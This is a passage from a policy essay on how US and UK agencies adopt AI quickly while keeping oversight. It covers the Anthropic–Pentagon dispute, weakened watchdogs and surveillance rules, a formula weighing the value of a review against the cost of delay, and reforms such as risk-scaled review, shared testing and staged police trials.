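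Both rulings can stand for now because the laws define the risk differently. Claude remains barred from the Pentagon's systems, including those run by its contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to the request because it had overturned three rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

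### Who should set the limits?

Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. The appeals court's majority wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Writing for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product that the military depends on. Another company's limits might also reflect values that most voters dislike. And if five suppliers each set their own limits, an officer using all five products has to know five sets of rules, and may worry that one will refuse a task in the middle of an operation.

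On the other hand, a model's maker knows a lot about where it fails, and companies are normally free to decide what they sell. Anthropic accepted that operational decisions belong to the military, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth said he had many to choose from. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, worried that other suppliers would now know that refusing Hegseth's terms could get them declared a threat to national security.

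The government has a better claim than a supplier to decide how its forces use AI. That justifies buying from another company, which nobody disputed the Pentagon could do, but it doesn't by itself justify punishing a company that refuses. Congress is also part of the elected government, and under "any lawful use" terms, the only limits are those Congress and the courts have already set. These currently allow an agency to run a language model over location data it has bought. Pentagon officials say they need no extra restriction because the law already bars mass surveillance of Americans, but this is reassuring only if one agrees with them that buying the data is not surveillance.

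Anthropic's terms would have been a poor substitute for a law, because they were only a promise in a contract and the company had no technical way to enforce them or to see what the Pentagon did with Claude. They were also narrower than many campaigners would like. The privacy group EPIC cites a New Yorker article suggesting that Anthropic was willing to let its models analyse foreign-intelligence data that includes Americans' messages. Customers can also switch to other suppliers. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks. OpenAI says that its deal bans mass domestic surveillance, but how much the ban prevents depends on what that phrase covers.

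### The state of the checks

If companies' terms do little to limit the agencies, much depends on public oversight bodies and rules, several of which are weaker than they were two years ago.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews American counter-terrorism programmes for their effect on privacy. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left only one of its five seats filled. The board needs three members to open a new inquiry or publish an official report. Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general that month, including the Pentagon's. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the FBI was closing the office that audited the bureau's use of surveillance powers.

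That office had dealt with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. The agencies also pick up the messages of Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search for those Americans' messages by name. In April 2024 a House proposal to require a warrant for such searches failed on a 212 to 212 tie. Congress then extended the law for two years, so the argument resumed in 2026, when EPIC again called for an end to the warrantless searches.

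AI complicates the rules because the rules depend on counting searches. Typing an American's name into a database is one search, but if an analyst asks a chatbot to summarise every message connected with Chicago, the software may look through thousands of Americans' messages even though the request names none of them. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a student article in the Texas Law Review, argues that people must be able to observe what such systems do.

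The government's AI rules have become vaguer for national security work. On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security with a new one. It requires agencies to respect civil liberties but does not explain how, leaving the details to a framework due in September. Just Security called Biden's version an important step but criticised it for giving agencies a lot of discretion and relying almost entirely on internal oversight.

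Civilian agencies have firmer rules for high-impact AI. The Office of Management and Budget requires them to test such tools, assess their effects and keep people in charge of them. An agency must stop using a tool that fails these requirements unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The Justice Department missed the April 2026 deadline, so the nine FBI tools without completed checks needed waivers or had to be switched off. The rules do not cover national security systems.

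States and cities have set many of the limits on how American police use AI, and those limits could also disappear. The White House has proposed a national AI law that would override state AI laws. The Regulatory Review points out that the proposal includes no minimum federal standard for police use, so a state that had restricted face recognition could lose its limits and have no federal ones to replace them.

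The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would require police software to keep automatic logs and trained people to supervise it. The European Commission has proposed postponing these rules.

Britain has no law specifically for police face recognition, so forces rely on their general powers, data protection law and national guidance. The Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated law in December 2025. In January 2026, while the consultation was still open, the government announced that the number of vans with live face-recognition cameras would rise from 10 to 50. The technology will probably be in use across much of the country before Parliament votes on the rules for it.

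### How AI can help overseers

Software can record every search, who made it and why, whereas a detective who follows a suspect on foot may leave no record. The Texas plate-reader search became public because the officer had typed the reason into a log, which 404 Media obtained. The sheriff said the woman's family feared for her safety. EFF, a digital rights group, later obtained documents showing that his deputies had also been investigating the death of the fetus. EFF has since reviewed more than 12 million logged searches of the same company's network and found that dozens of agencies had used it in connection with protests.

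Nobody can read 12 million entries, but software can help auditors choose which ones to read. Suppose officers make a million searches a year, of which 1,000 are improper. An auditor who checks 10,000 at random will find about ten improper ones. If software flags 10,000 suspicious searches, including 600 of the improper ones, an auditor who checks those will find 60 times as many for the same effort. An officer who types only "investigation" as the reason for a search will be harder to catch.

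Researchers at Stanford University have done something similar with body-camera footage, most of which goes unwatched. In a 2017 study, Rob Voigt and colleagues used software to rate how respectfully police in Oakland, California, spoke in transcripts of 981 traffic stops. Officers were less respectful to Black drivers than to white ones, even after the researchers allowed for the officer's race, the seriousness of the offence and the result of the stop. A supervisor would have needed 183 hours to watch the recordings, and might not have noticed a pattern that appears only across hundreds of conversations.

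Logs help oversight only if the software keeps them and an outsider can read them. EFF reported in 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not save the AI's original draft, so nobody could check later which words were the officer's. California passed a law that year requiring police to keep the first draft. The version of Claude that the Pentagon used recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not see the scores. These records could help an inspector general who asked for them, but they would not alert anyone outside the government.

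The FBI's Section 702 searches show the value and limits of such records. After repeated violations, the bureau changed its software so that staff had to opt in to searching this data and write down a reason. Its searches for Americans fell from about three million in 2021 to under 6,000 in 2024, according to the Director of National Intelligence's annual reports, though a single investigation of Russian hacking accounted for well over a million of the 2021 searches. But the Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2025 that FBI staff had also used a filtering tool whose searches the bureau did not record in the same way.

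### Haste or politics?

In the United States, political choices that had little to do with the speed of AI adoption caused most of the weakening of oversight. Trump emptied the privacy board 11 months before the Pentagon opened its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil. Agencies were buying location data by 2020, and the House declined to require warrants for Section 702 searches in 2024. All this would have happened without the Pentagon's adoption of chatbots. A government could also adopt AI quickly and keep its oversight bodies at full strength.

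Haste caused more of the harm in the Anthropic dispute. The Pentagon conceded in the San Francisco case that it had skipped required steps, and Lin ruled that the omission mattered. But the Washington court held that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic first and hear its side afterward. When Anthropic asked the same court in April to suspend the label, the judges declined to interfere with how the Pentagon gets its AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If judges let agencies postpone hearings when a matter is urgent, an agency that is always in a hurry may seldom have to explain itself before it acts.

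Fast adoption can also weaken oversight without anyone intending it. Suppose a watchdog has enough staff to check 500 of the 10,000 searches that an intelligence service makes each month, or 5 percent. If AI lets the service make 100,000 searches, the same staff can check only 0.5 percent. The watchdog has to grow with the service, as the Dutch overseers were supposed to in 2024, or get better tools.

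## How could agencies adopt AI faster without losing safeguards?

A new AI tool might wait 11 months in a queue before three months of testing. Only the testing could reveal a dangerous fault. To speed up without giving up its safeguards, an agency has to know how much protection it gets from each month of delay.

### When is a review worth the wait?

A simple formula compares what a review prevents with what it costs. The review is worth its time if

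c × p × H > B × T

Here p is the chance that the tool has a serious fault, H is the harm the fault would do, and c is the share of such faults that the review catches and fixes. B is the tool's average monthly benefit, and T is how many months the review delays the tool.

Suppose a police force wants a tool that makes rough translations of foreign messages, which a human translator checks before anyone relies on them. The tool is worth £20,000 a month. (All the figures here are invented.) It has a one in ten chance of a serious fault, which would cost £50,000 to put right, and a review would catch 80 percent of such faults. On average, the review prevents 0.8 × 0.1 × £50,000, or £4,000, of harm. A six-day delay loses the force the same amount in benefits, so it should review the tool for less than six days and then start using it.

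The other tool, which matches faces, has a three in ten chance of a serious fault that would do £1 million of harm, mostly through wrongful arrests. A review that catches 80 percent of such faults prevents £240,000 of harm on average, enough to justify up to 12 months of delay. If the review takes three months, it costs £60,000 and leaves the public and the force £180,000 better off. A three-month review of the translation tool would also cost £60,000 but would prevent only £4,000 of harm.

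The formula can also help set the length of a test, because testers usually find the most obvious faults early. Suppose the first month of testing the face-matching tool catches 50 percent of serious faults, the second another 20 percent, the third 10 percent and the fourth 5 percent. The third month prevents £30,000 of harm, and the delay costs £20,000. The fourth would prevent only £15,000 of harm at the same cost, so the testers should stop after three months.

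Now suppose the tool waits 11 months before the testers look at it, the average wait that the FBI's pending cases would have reached by January 2025. T rises from three months to 14, and the lost benefit from £60,000 to £280,000, but c stays at 80 percent. The review now costs £40,000 more than it prevents. Scrapping it would save that £40,000, but keeping it and removing the queue would save £220,000.

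T includes only the delay that the review adds. If testers work while the agency waits for its budget, T is close to zero and almost any useful test is worth doing. The testers will have to repeat some of their work if the model changes in the meantime.

Agencies can shorten a review queue by hiring more reviewers or setting deadlines, but deadlines may make reviews worse. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, who had to work to deadlines. Approval times fell sharply. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than other drugs. The agency's staff disputed the data, so the size of the danger is uncertain.

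### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows p or H before people have used a tool, so an agency can get almost any answer by choosing its guesses. The formula is more useful for working out what someone must believe to hold a position. For example, an official who opposes a one-month test of the face-matching tool must think the test would prevent less than £20,000 of harm.

The answer also depends on whose losses the agency counts. A force benefits from face matching, but the tool's mistakes may harm someone else. Suppose the force counts only the compensation it has to pay, and this comes to a tenth of the harm. In its calculation, H falls from £1 million to £100,000, and the longest delay worth accepting falls from 12 months to about five weeks. The three-month review would then look like a waste of money, although the tool would be just as dangerous.

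A sum of money also cannot measure irreversible harm, such as Angela Lipps's months in custody or the extra year of abuse a child suffers when police are slow to find them. An agency could therefore set a few tests that it never skips, regardless of the formula's result, and let staff use urgently needed tools early under close supervision.

American law has a similar way of weighing safeguards. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court considered what a person could lose, the risk of a wrong decision, how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. These correspond roughly to H, p, c and B × T. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University, and his co-authors argue that the test implicitly requires agencies to evaluate their decisions, and that courts and agencies have neglected this because the ruling did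 not spell it out. (Courts apply other rules to arrests, but a police force needs the same information about errors.)

### What each reform changes

| Reform | What it changes | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines for new models | Cuts T | Testers stop too early, so c falls |
| Waivers of internal rules | Cuts T | The agency drops a check that was finding faults |
| Review scaled to risk | Cuts T for low-risk tools | Staff describe a risky use as harmless |
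| Shared testing | Makes tests cheaper and can raise c | One mistake reaches every agency |
| Reusable security approvals | Cuts T for every agency after the first | Nobody notices a local weakness |
| Staged trials | Cuts H, because a fault reaches fewer people | The trial never ends, or nobody acts on it |

### The Pentagon's 30-day target

Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy relies mainly on deadlines and waivers. He ordered that new models reach the forces within 30 days of release and gave the Department of War six months to demonstrate seven leading AI projects. An office that refuses to share data with the department's AI chief must justify the refusal within seven days. Hegseth also wanted parts of the department to accept one another's security approvals quickly. In a speech that month, he said barriers such as testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks", according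 to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

His claim that the risks of slowness "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" implies that B × T is larger than c × p × H across the whole department. That may well be true of a chatbot that drafts travel forms, but it is much harder to believe of software that picks targets. The same 30-day target applies to both.

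The best result so far is the growth of GenAI.mil. The platform had almost 1.7 million users by the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*) and more than 2 million in a single week in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The September figure is about two-thirds of the workforce, and a weekly count is better evidence of regular use than the earlier totals. But the platform opened a month before the strategy came out, so the strategy can't account for all of its growth.

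New models have arrived more slowly than Hegseth promised. In January he said that Grok would join the platform "later this month", and *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was due in early July. Both became available on 31 August, and only for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). These delays are not a strict test of the 30-day target, because adding a new supplier takes more work than updating a model that staff already use. There seem to be no public figures on how soon new versions of Gemini reach the platform.

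The other results look worse. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in August that the department had missed its July deadline for the demonstrations and had not said how the projects were going. They cited a mid-2026 survey in which none of the department's decision-makers reported getting a security authorization in under six months. Offices that were supposed to reuse an approval often repeated the whole review.

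Kane and Chaudhry also estimate that a single authorization can take 12 to 18 months, well above Courtney's estimate of three to six months or longer. If they are right, the intelligence analyst who wanted a tool for shipping records could wait 33 to 51 months, instead of 24 to 39. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter controls on AI, but both writers support most of the Pentagon's work to remove barriers. They argue, however, that waivers cannot solve the department's capacity problem.

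The shortage of testers is well documented. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) explains that the Pentagon created its Responsible AI programme partly to speed up adoption, because people are quicker to use systems they trust. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office running the programme had filled three of its ten posts in February. By then the department had reported 378 AI use cases, or 126 for each member of the office, although the armed services do much of the work themselves.

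The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises the same audit. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that the council could have helped with problems they had in those months. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out how others were governing their AI.

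The strategy did not cause all of this. The council had stopped meeting a year before Hegseth signed it, and in May 2025 he cut the staff of the Pentagon's main testing office, by about half according to Kane and Chaudhry and by nearly 74 percent according to Steckler. The difference may depend on whether contractors are counted. But Congress authorised three new bodies to test and oversee military AI, and by August 2026 the department had missed the deadlines for setting up all three.

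Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, said in May that bringing the department's innovation offices together under its technology chief had let his office "move much more quickly", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He may be right about his office, but the public evidence shows faster adoption mainly of chatbots for office work, where moving fast was least risky.

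### Keeping the tests and shortening them

Steckler wants testing and oversight to be "modernized, not eliminated". He argues that soldiers refuse to use equipment they don't trust, so skipping tests may save no time. He also wants the amount of testing to depend on the system. Soldiers can try a cheap drone in the field and throw it away if it fails, while a new fighter aircraft may need years of trials.

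His examples show the danger of haste fairly well. The Pentagon quickly bought Switchblade drones under its Replicator programme, but they performed poorly in Ukraine because limited early testing had left them unready for jamming. In the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production and lost more of the aircraft to engine trouble than to enemy fire. His example of delay is that American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan waited years for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and hundreds died. Case studies like these can't show whether haste or delay is the more common mistake.

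Kane and Chaudhry suggest giving frequently updated models a quick, provisional security approval and then monitoring them. This would shorten the security review, which checks whether a model could endanger the network it runs on. They would still require a separate capability test, to check that the model does its job, before anyone used it for targeting.

The capability test matters because even a perfect security review would not have revealed Maven's error rate. In Army evaluations in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. It may have improved a great deal since then, but no newer figures are public, and Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody can say how many of its identifications in the Iran war were correct.

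Under their proposal, a provisionally approved model may already be running before anyone finds a security flaw in it. That risk is easier to accept on an office network than on one that holds informants' names. There are also no results yet to judge the proposal by.

### Matching the review to the risk

A police leader at the San Francisco meeting wanted a scale of AI risk, like the scales American officers use to decide how much force is appropriate. "Translation services aren't the risk that facial recognition is," the participant said, according to the National Policing Institute. The state of Georgia already requires its agencies to classify each use of AI as low, medium or high risk before they go ahead.

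The time saved could be large. Suppose a review board can examine eight tools a year and has 16 waiting, so the last one waits two years. If ten of them are low-risk and need only a short check by their own managers, the board can finish the other six in nine months.

The risk rating has to cover the use as well as the tool. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian builder after Facebook's software translated his caption "good morning" as "attack them". Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Using the same software to get the gist of foreign news would have been harmless. An agency that rated all translation as low risk would miss this difference. Staff who want a tool quickly also have a reason to choose the lower rating, so someone outside the team should check a sample of the ratings.

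American intelligence agencies have had common guidance since 2020, when the Director of National Intelligence published an AI ethics framework. It consists mostly of questions, such as what a system is for, who is accountable for it, how staff have tested it and how often they will review it. It is explicitly not a checklist, so an analyst who summarises newspapers can give much shorter answers than a team that tracks suspects. But the framework sets no time limit for a decision, so an agency can follow it carefully and still leave a tool waiting a year for approval.

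There is little direct evidence that risk ratings make adoption both faster and safe. Georgia has not published a comparison of its projects before and after it introduced the ratings. The main argument for them is that keeping a harmless tool in a long queue delays its users without protecting anyone.

### Testing once for many agencies

A single police force can hardly detect a rare fault in an AI tool. Suppose a force will accept a face-matching tool only if no more than one alert in 200 is wrong. To be 95 percent confident that the tool meets this standard, the force needs to see about 600 alerts in a row without a mistake, because a tool with an error rate of exactly one in 200 would get through that many only about 5 percent of the time. At ten alerts a month each, one force would need five years to collect 600 alerts, while all 43 forces in England and Wales could do so in about six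 weeks by pooling their results.

Britain's PoliceAI centre, which has no results yet, could organise this kind of testing. It has promised independent tests and plans a public register of the AI tools in use. The register may be as useful as the tests, because a force could see which others have a tool and ask them how well it works.

A national centre can also hold up every force at once. RUSI's *Police.AI*, a commentary from a London security think tank, supports joint buying because it could lower prices and spare suppliers from dealing with 43 sets of rules. But it also describes the national police data service that was due in 2020. By 2021 its expected cost had risen by 68 percent to £1.1 billion, and in early 2026 it was still not in use. (RUSI put PoliceAI's budget at £125 million before the centre opened. The government announced £75 million at the launch.)

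RUSI adds that reducing officers' paperwork could make police AI less effective. If officers record fewer details about each crime, the models will have worse data to learn from. A national test can't detect this in advance, so each force also needs a short check on its own records.

American police have no equivalent of PoliceAI, but states could do part of its work. Georgia has a laboratory where public bodies try out AI before using it on the public, and staff must take ethics training before a tool goes into service. Demand from cities, universities and transport authorities has already exceeded the laboratory's original capacity, though that doesn't show that its trials catch faults. A 30-officer department that can't afford a $50,000 test might be able to get one through a state laboratory.

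Federal agencies don't yet share much of what they learn. GAO found that the agencies it examined, including the Defense and Homeland Security departments, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Suppliers can also restrict sharing. Ho and Martin describe an AI company that offered its product to a law school under a licence that prohibited any "test or review". A police force that signed such a contract could not legally warn neighbouring forces about what it had found. Agencies should refuse such terms, which would take no extra time.

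Somewhat better evidence supports reusable security approvals. Since 2011 the federal FedRAMP program has let American agencies reuse security reviews of cloud services. It was slow for years, but in 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs it, said it had cut the wait for an authorization from more than a year to about five weeks. That figure is the agency's own, and it doesn't show whether the reviews still catch as many flaws. The Pentagon's experience suggests that allowing officials to reuse an approval achieves little if they insist on repeating the review.

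### Trials that can fail

Staged trials have the best evidence of any of these reforms. They showed police in Manchester, New Hampshire, and Anchorage, Alaska, that Draft One did not suit them before they committed to it. Chicago's police ran no such trial for their list of people at risk.

A small trial limits the damage from faults that earlier tests missed. If a force with 20 stations tries a tool in one of them, a fault that would have done £1 million of harm across the force does about £50,000. That station also benefits straight away, so the force doesn't have to choose between waiting and taking the full risk.

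A police force should decide before a trial which results would end it. Suppose it tests software that summarises interviews, and staff compare 200 summaries with the recordings. The force could agree to drop the software if more than ten summaries contain a serious mistake, and to extend it to other stations if at most four do and detectives save at least ten minutes per interview. Any other result would lead to one more trial with a fixed end date. Without a rule like this, the people who chose the software will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

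Agencies also need a rule for when a trial should move into regular use, because keeping a successful tool in a trial for two years adds another delay. According to the National Policing Institute, a Microsoft employee at the San Francisco meeting presented figures suggesting that 57 percent of public agencies around the world had several AI experiments under way, while only 12 percent had moved such projects into regular use. Microsoft would like agencies to buy more, though, and some of those experiments deserved to end.

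Approval also can't be permanent. Suppliers keep changing their models, so an agency has to keep testing a tool after adopting it. Stanford's November 2026 guidance, *A Blueprint for Evaluating AI in Public Administration*, by Danielle Sutton, Vera Lummis and Ho, covers how government agencies can evaluate AI in high-stakes public services. A police force could simply run the same 200 interviews through each new version and compare the mistakes. That would take days, so it could fit within the Pentagon's 30 days.

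PoliceAI's timetable will make it hard to act on poor trial results. The centre's first-year trials run until about June 2027, and it plans to reach all 43 forces by 2027. Even if the deadline is the end of that year, the centre will have only about six months to study the results, fix any faults and install the tools. If ministers insist on the date whatever the trials find, the trials will not work as a safeguard.

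A police force should have the right to cancel written into its contract before a software trial begins. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that when new equipment failed, his unit would "simply stop using it." That is easy with a cheap drone, but much harder for a force that has a five-year contract and a chief who has praised the software in public.
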